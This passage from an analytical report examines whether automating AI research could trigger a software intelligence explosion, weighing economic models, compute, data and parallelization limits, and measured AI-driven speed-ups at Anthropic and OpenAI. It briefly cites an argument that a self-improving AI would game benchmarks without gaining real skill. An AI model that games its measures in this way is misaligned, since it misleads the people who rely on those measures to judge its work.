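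If he is right, bottleneck tasks are a smaller obstacle than diminishing returns. Replacing the borrowed elasticity with no substitution between tasks lowers the central estimate of capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still above one. The curve for task lengths is also uncertain. Tadepalli fitted it to tasks that took people more than four hours, and METR had measured times for only 15 of those, the longest at 18.5 hours. When he included tasks of more than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automated only about 30 percent of the remaining work. Capability returns stay above one with this curve alone, but fall to about 0.5 if there is also no substitution between tasks.

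A greater weakness is that Tadepalli treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty. In his model, an AI that can do eight-hour tasks can also do every shorter task. GPT-6's debugging failures suggest otherwise, since the best AI systems complete other research tasks that take people hours or days. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and METR says they differ systematically from real work. The last tasks left to people may be hard because nobody can say precisely what a good result would look like. In that case, the human share could stop shrinking while the measured time horizon kept growing.

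The efficiency estimate depends heavily on one of its four sources. Three of them put the yearly gain between about 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold. The fourth, from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, counts only improvements that help models of every size, and finds a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period from 2012 to 2023. Leaving it out and keeping the relative weights of the others raises efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

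Even when both returns are above one, the acceleration may be slow. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, each further doubling of cumulative research eventually makes progress only about 5 percent faster. His definition of an explosion requires acceleration that sustains itself, which is a much weaker condition than making years of progress in months. His conditions also describe the long run and include no dates.

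The model leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out an effect that could make one more likely, because it would count AI becoming better than any person at choosing research directions only as higher efficiency on that task. Within each task, Tadepalli still assumes that enough adequate work is as good as a little outstanding work. He thinks this is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, but his objection about Radford applies just as much to the task of choosing research directions. He says his equations are unsuited to the case in which AI does all the work, because people always do some of it in them.

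### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones is Charles Jones, whose equation the software estimates use.) They call tasks "weak links" because total output depends most on the ones people and machines do worst. They set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3, about half of Tadepalli's value.

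With an elasticity that low, even infinite productivity in one part of the economy would raise total output only a little. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and an infinite amount of it would raise total output by less than 1 percent. If AI became infinitely productive at half of what workers now do, which accounts for about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. These calculations assume that displaced workers do not move to other tasks, while Tadepalli's formula assumes that they do. Under his formula, with an elasticity of 0.3, research could still rise to about 2.7 times its original level after AI took over half the tasks, and to about 27 times after it took over nine tenths.

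Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much productivity growth the United States would have lost if businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks. At least 87 percent of the growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, which supports Tadepalli's point that efficiency is not enough by itself. The figure is uncertain because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines were doing in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure falls to 57 percent.

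They then simulated the future in a model where automation produces ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

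Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites a version of the paper in which growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

The speed of automation also explains much of the difference between these results and Tadepalli's. In both models, whether growth explodes depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks compared with how fast the resources for research grow. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the human share in American business has been shrinking by 1.7 percent a year, and use 4 percent for their fast case. Tadepalli's figures imply that software progress alone shrinks the human share of AI research by nearly 70 percent a year. Their estimate draws on seven decades of economic data and his on a few years of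 test results, but no earlier machine improved so quickly at such a wide range of intellectual tasks.

The two models also cover different work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. None of these is part of AI research, which takes place mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate AI research before most other work. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent that order, because it assumes that research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy and that a single process automates both. The slow growth in their model is therefore better evidence about how quickly the world economy would change than about whether AI software would improve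 faster and faster.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI might keep getting better at the narrow skills that improve AI systems, without similar progress at the broad range of work that the economy needs. Software progress would then accelerate with little visible effect outside the AI companies.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones applies the idea of weak links to research. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He thinks growth will accelerate only when AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links could bring the dangers forward even as they delay the benefits, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone could misuse an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology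 lab, so the century could be dangerous even if economic growth stayed slow.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

The economists who have worked most closely with the newer argument's defenders conclude that automating AI research can produce explosive growth under some conditions. Their paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), models several fields of research that help one another. Better software can speed up chip design, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers to improve the software. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone is not.

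In one simple simulation, AI fully automated software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth reached infinity within six years. The researchers who ran it also found that bottleneck tasks do not change the basic result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite this as indirect evidence that such tasks need not prevent an explosion when automation advances quickly in both software and hardware research. They admit that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

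The six-year simulation assumes that AI has already gotten past the bottlenecks in software research, so it is not evidence that AI can. Relying on hardware too loses some of the speed that made the software loop attractive, because new chips take years. The finding that AI can overcome bottlenecks by improving both software and hardware is therefore better evidence for an explosion over several years than for one over a few months.

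Even if people always have to do a tenth of AI research, Tadepalli's formula allows research output to rise by a factor of 10 if tasks cannot substitute for one another, and by about 370 if his elasticity of substitution is right. Output could then rise no further without more people, so diminishing returns would slow progress again. But a company with ten times its present research output, even for a year or two, could make a great deal of progress before then.

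## Limits set by computing power, data and time

Even if AI could do every task in AI research, it would still need chips to run experiments, data to learn from and time for training to finish. The condition that r must exceed one does not account for these needs. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers might grow a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, so the newer argument depends on research continuing to speed up while only one of its inputs grows.

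A limit that makes every improvement take 50% longer slows the explosion, but each step can still be quicker than the one before. If a limit instead caps research effort, so that adding researchers cannot increase it, diminishing returns eventually stop the acceleration.

### Can more researchers make up for too few experiments?

AI companies often use a large part of their computing power for experiments, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If the number of AI researchers grew and the number of chips did not, each researcher would have less computing power. Researchers could respond by planning experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. How well this would work depends on another elasticity of substitution, between research labour and computing power.

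In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of this elasticity. In their model, an elasticity above one leaves the usual condition for an explosion, r above one, unchanged. If the elasticity is below one, the number of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers would keep speeding up, which they consider fairly implausible.

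The table applies their formula to a company that adds researchers but no chips. It shows research effort relative to its starting level, and gives labour and compute equal weight purely for illustration.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the elasticity is exactly one, extra researchers always help, but r must be higher for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill assumed this middle case in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, which cut their estimates of r to a third, so the uncorrected r would have to exceed three for progress to accelerate.

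Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from what companies bought as prices changed. If companies buy much more compute per employee when researchers become expensive relative to compute, they can probably substitute one for the other. The study used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

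Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growth of the largest training runs. Researchers may learn little from testing a small model about one thousands of times larger, so the two counted experiments by dividing a company's research compute by its training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

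The two estimates differ because they imply different prices for an experiment. If a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow a thousandfold, and useful experiments stay the same size, the company can run a thousand times as many. If experiments must instead grow with the largest run, the company can run no more than before, because each one uses a thousand times as much compute. In the first case, experiments became cheaper and companies bought more of them. In the second, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers were a poor substitute for them.

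Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The second estimate therefore assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but chips set a ceiling when the value is below one.

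Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that AI researchers might find better ways to do this, reduce the compute that experiments need, or find improvements that need no experiments. But a single improvement in prediction would raise the limit on experiments without removing it. Whitfill and Wu point out that a company able to learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many. More efficient algorithms would not remove the limit either, because they would improve the company's main model as much as its experiments.

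If the first estimate is right, a chip shortage would slow research but not stop it from accelerating. If the second is right, a software intelligence explosion is very unlikely unless AI researchers keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

### Software gains that depended on larger computers

Experiments support Chan and colleagues' suspicion that chips produced some of the gains attributed to software. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train language models halved every eight months, which implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

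The researchers trained small language models with and without several well-known improvements. Most of these cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 22-fold gain, but the combination they tested achieved only about eightfold. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

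Gundlach and colleagues then compared two kinds of neural network at different sizes. Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, were the standard for language before 2017, and transformers underlie today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 put the transformer's advantage at 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold gain, which also grew with scale.

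These two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The total they reconstructed was 3,360-fold, about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. The largest transformer in their scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), so the figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation. They also left out everything since 2023, including reasoning models.

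Their results show how a company could appear to make steady software progress without inventing anything. They considered a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern transformer design. These models become about 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The yearly gain comes entirely from using more compute with an old invention, so it would stop if the company stopped adding chips.

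Davidson accepts that this could be a serious obstacle. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r and could "very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r would put them all below one.

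The loss could be smaller for a company that already has enormous computers. If its AI researchers invented something as important as the transformer, the company could use it at full scale immediately. It would lose only the extra benefit that inventions bring as training runs grow. But Gundlach and colleagues add that such an invention may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. AI researchers limited to small experiments might discard it.

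### Learning without human examples

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data. AI companies have improved their data partly by filtering out poor text and paying experts to show how they work. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Experts cannot help in this way once AI is better than they are.

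Davidson considers three kinds of data shortage and worries least about having too little data of familiar kinds. Better software means getting the same ability from less data as well as less compute, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. With a fixed number of chips, a company could not train on vastly more data anyway.

The second shortage is of high-quality examples. Once AI is better than human experts, it has to create better examples than people can provide. It could do this by thinking about a problem for longer, or by designing tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Davidson expects both to work, but they take more resources than copying experts.

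The third shortage would appear when AI researchers invent new methods. Today's models can explain how transformers work because their training data includes millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people have written about them. Only a few AI-written papers would cover a new method. This would matter less if AI learned as efficiently as people do, but language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. AI could therefore match human researchers on today's methods but fall behind them on methods it had just invented. Davidson calls the effort needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

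Davidson thinks shortages of data and time would slow an explosion but not prevent it. In his example for Forethought, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. A data shortage might stretch these periods to six months and six weeks. Both would be 50 percent longer, but the second would still be much shorter than the first. He would be surprised if such shortages made an explosion take more than twice as long.

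The example assumes that the shortage adds the same proportion of time to each step, and that the second step would otherwise be four times as fast as the first. If returns are only a little above one, a much smaller increase in difficulty from one step to the next would stop progress from accelerating. If r is 1.2 and doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, each doubling of software takes about 11 percent less time than the one before. Progress would then stop accelerating if producing good data made each doubling about 12 percent harder than the last. Davidson gives a reason to expect a constant penalty, since AI would lack human examples at every step above human level. But the penalty would grow if AI had to think for longer each time to improve on its own examples.

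Davidson is more worried about a shortage of data before full automation. AI has plenty of code to train on, but few records of researchers using good judgement about what to try next. If skills AI learns in one kind of task transfer poorly to others, companies may have to create data for most parts of the research process. Davidson thinks this could significantly delay the automation of AI research, which would postpone an explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

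Data is also a smaller problem when AI can check its own work. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Chan and colleagues expect the same approach to work in much of AI research, because an AI system can change a training method and quickly see whether the result improves. In biology, it might have to wait for laboratory results, which are slower and less reliable.

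A quick check is only useful if it measures the right thing. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because it would become very good at the tests without becoming equally good at work outside the laboratory. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Ord, discussing efficiency, writes that even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not succeed in fields where there is no clean way to score an answer.

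Davidson replies that AI researchers would be looking for better ways to learn, and that these transfer more easily than particular skills. A neural network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the method used to train AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, works for both. Similarly, the transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. If AI researchers found a way to learn from as few examples as people need, it could probably be used for other jobs too.

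The argument is weakest on whether they would find one. Davidson admits that it is unclear how much better language models have become at learning from less data. If they have improved little, past software progress is poor evidence that the loop would bring about such an improvement. Without it, AI research might still accelerate, but the results would be much less useful in other fields.

### How many researchers can work at once?

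More chips would ease the shortage of compute, but they would not guarantee that millions of AI researchers could work together usefully. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, compares research with manufacturing. Adding an identical factory doubles output, but adding an identical research team may just repeat the first team's discoveries, which has no value.

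Charles Jones's equation allows for some duplication, but it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, an objection Ho and Whitfill also raised. Trammell illustrates the limit with a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test changes several times over.

Trammell identifies two causes of this limit in AI research. Some steps in an experiment cannot begin until earlier ones have finished, so extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but do not shorten any single one. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Automated researchers have an advantage here because they can share code and records without years of training, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests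 that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the models, parallelization technology, which is anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. One example is the agent teams that Anthropic developed to coordinate many AI systems. The scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, limits progress.

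Suppose a company has 10,000 AI researchers, the most that can work usefully on its project. Their number doubles every three months, while the number who can work usefully doubles only once a year, as coordination improves. After a year, the company has 160,000 researchers, but only 20,000 of them can do useful work on the project.

Trammell distinguishes three outcomes, assuming r is high enough for an explosion in the usual model. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the explosion happens as that model predicts. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI software, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, there is no explosion, because automation may make progress faster but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

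Nobody knows which outcome to expect. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical data are a poor guide to what would happen with millions of researchers. He suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period and measuring when extra agents stop helping. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools.

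MacAskill and Moorhouse had already raised a version of the problem in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, noting that a growing AI workforce might first take the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving work that is harder to share. AI could also speed up research by becoming smarter, even if no more researchers could join in. Trammell expects automation to greatly accelerate innovation in any case. He objects mainly to forecasts based on the assumption that a huge workforce is enough for an explosion and that past growth rates can predict its date.

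### Waiting for training to finish

Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow an explosion. Companies could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by making training more efficient. But with the same chips, a company that doubles its training efficiency can either train an equally good model in half the time or use the full time to train a better one. Davidson thinks a very fast explosion would probably require companies to use less compute for training.

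In the simple models of the software loop, each improvement immediately begins to help with the next one. If r is 3 and the first doubling of software takes 30 days, the fifth takes less than five days. Nobody could train a leading AI model from scratch that quickly today, so gains at that speed would have to come from changes that do not require a new training run.

Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one pass around the loop takes. He expects the fastest loops, such as changes to scaffolding, to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same.

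He proves that ability cannot reach infinity by any finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each trip around the loop takes at least a week, a company can complete at most 52 trips in a year, and only a finite number by any date. Each trip adds a finite amount of ability, however large, so the total is also finite.

The time per trip must shrink towards zero, but that may not be enough. If the first trip takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month and so on, the total time still grows without limit. If the first trip takes a month and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into two months. Ord calls the requirement that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time the Zeno condition. His theorem also requires the total improvement to grow without limit, but the gains from each trip do not have to get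 larger.

The table compares three loops. Each starts with an ability of 1 and takes three months to double it for the first time.

| Months | Trips always take 3 months, gains increase | Trips halve in length, each doubles ability | Trips halve in length but never take less than half a month, each doubles ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | no finite value | 16 |
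| 9 | 64 | | 1,024 |
| 12 | 1,024 | | 65,536 |
| 15 | 32,768 | | 4,194,304 |

In the first loop, successive trips multiply ability by 2, 4, 8 and so on, so ability grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. In the second loop, ability becomes infinite after six months. The third loop matches the second until it reaches its minimum trip length, then grows exponentially, doubling every half month. It still stays ahead of the first loop for more than two years.

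A model without waiting times produces the same kind of growth as the first loop if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, as in Ord's alternative to the economists' equation:

dA/dt = k × A × log(A)

Here A could be the number of AI researchers. Each researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, perhaps because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. In another of his examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting value. Its growth would keep accelerating after that, but it would never reach infinity.

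Ord thinks this intermediate case is more likely than growth towards infinity, because he doubts that companies can bring the generation time close to zero. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened that time, continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate once it could get no shorter, and finally level off. The limits of chips, neural networks or available data might cause the plateau, which could be far below the highest intelligence physically possible.

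A minimum generation time would therefore shorten the period of acceleration without ruling out an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, which only requires years of progress to fit into months. If AI made progress ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress, which Ord considers dangerous even without further acceleration. But if every important improvement needed a new three-month training run, companies could complete only four rounds a year, and each round would have to bring a very large gain to keep up that pace.

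Because generation time matters so much, Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report it, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

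## What measurements inside AI companies show

The estimates of r come from years when people did almost all AI research. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of that research AI now does, and in November METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic. A company can count its AI systems' work every month, whereas estimates of the world's population in 5000 BCE are unlikely to get much better. It is harder to work out from the companies' counts how much faster progress has become and whether it would keep accelerating by itself.

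### Anthropic's own counts

Anthropic has published figures on several kinds of work. In the table, merged code is code that has become part of the company's software.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | over 80% in May 2026 | over 90% in September 2026 |
| Merged code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | 2.5 times in late 2025 | 8 times in spring 2026 |
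| Success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks | about 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| Speed-up Claude achieves on a test piece of training code | about 3 times in May 2025 | about 52 times in April 2026 |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for 2025 models | 64% in April 2026 |
| Share of research and development that Claude led | under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

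Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported the May figure for code and the results on coding tasks. It noted that these numbers were unaudited and that Anthropic had filed to go public days earlier. The September figure for code comes from Anthropic's October securities filing.

The last row comes closest to measuring what the newer argument depends on, because leading research involves more than writing code. Anthropic published it in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people still supervised the work that counted as led by Claude. A model might overrate work done by a copy of itself. The same bias would have raised the February figure too, so the increase is better evidence than the level, provided the rating method stayed the same.

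Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this forecast with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. But the trend covers only six months, and the last parts of research to be automated may be the hardest to automate.

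Even if the 26 percent figure is correct, it doesn't determine how much AI speeds up research. If AI fully automated a quarter of the tasks and people moved to the rest, research output under Tadepalli's formula would rise to at most 1.35 times its old level with no substitution between tasks, or about 2.2 times with his preferred elasticity. AI also helps with work that people lead, which could raise either figure.

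### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

The amount of code produced per person is more informative than the share Claude writes. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. If she now writes 10 and Claude writes 90, Claude's share is 90 percent, but the total is unchanged. If she still writes 100 and Claude adds 900, the share is also 90 percent, but there is ten times as much code. Even so, Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code per person "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

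In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. The simplest version of the calculation is:

researcher speed-up = M^β

M is how many times more code each person produces, and β is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8, β is one half, and AI helps with nothing else, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

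Kwa then varied how easily code can substitute for other research work, and his estimate of the overall speed-up hardly changed. If extra code is of little use by itself, researchers should have shifted time from coding to other tasks. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. That would have freed enough time for the other tasks to leave the overall speed-up at 2.75.

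Faster researchers still have to share a limited number of chips. Kwa uses a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of AI research depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up research about 1.8-fold. The eightfold rise in code therefore corresponds to less than a doubling of research speed, even before adjusting for the quality of the code.

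In an earlier METR trial, developers' completed changes contained roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for this would lower Kwa's estimate of the researcher speed-up to about 2. Another reason for doubt is that people ask AI for code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool at METR that draws a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagreed.

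According to Anthropic's October filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa's formula would convert that into an almost sevenfold speed-up, compared with less than threefold one quarter earlier. It seems more likely that much of the additional code had little value than that researchers became more than twice as productive in three months.

Surveying staff avoids counting lines of code but introduces other errors. In March 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one natural reading of that number, that AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four hours in each hour that passes, in meetings as well as in coding. The post concluded that this was very unlikely.

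Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. The result shows how badly people can judge their own speed. It doesn't show that AI slows anyone down now, because the developers used much weaker AI than today's and many had little experience with it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

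METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers and asked separately about speed and value, because a person can finish many more tasks without producing much more value. It defined value as what the respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. The self-reported gains ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold, well below those at Anthropic. Some of the difference may be real, since Anthropic's staff had access to stronger models.

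### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met this goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

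By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

An agent's day measures time rather than useful work, so OpenAI had an AI system classify whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over six months needed at least one human intervention.

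OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's categories, which range from deciding what to study to communicating results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output. That fits the worry that research taste will be among the last things automated, although a short plan can matter more than thousands of lines of code.

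Some of the most persuasive evidence is informal. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The drop reflects a decline in a real obstacle to research, which nobody had designed as a test for AI.

Researchers also ran more experiments on average, with the number per researcher reaching a record in August. OpenAI could not credit the increase to AI alone, because its supply of chips had grown a great deal over the same period. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computers. In the following week, Astra-class models used 59 percent fewer chips in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. This suggests that researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one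 would expect if compute is already a limit.

OpenAI did not estimate how much faster its research had become overall, and it expects progress to lag behind these measures because of bottleneck tasks. The company has commercial reasons to advertise an automated researcher, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers at the same time as the announcement and called for companies to slow down.

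### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the overall pace directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

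METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On Epoch's own index, a model gains about 7 points when its training compute triples, so doubling the index's rate of increase is like doubling the growth rate of effective compute.

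| Way of measuring | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

According to the main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. The last row is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison misleading.

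The result also depends on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could see one large jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no other change in the rate of progress.

METR's judgement about what caused the acceleration matters more for the newer argument than the exact speed. It guessed that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that the simplest alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, could not account for the acceleration.

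Another possible cause is a new way of training models. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But reasoning models first appeared during METR's comparison period, so their arrival should already have raised the rate for that period. Later improvements in training them could still explain part of the acceleration that followed, and AI may have helped make those improvements.

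METR's explanation is valuable because METR had access to non-public information, but readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact that information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

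Secrecy did not obviously bias the result upwards. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's public statement was also lower than METR's estimate. The company wrote in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of that report was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97.

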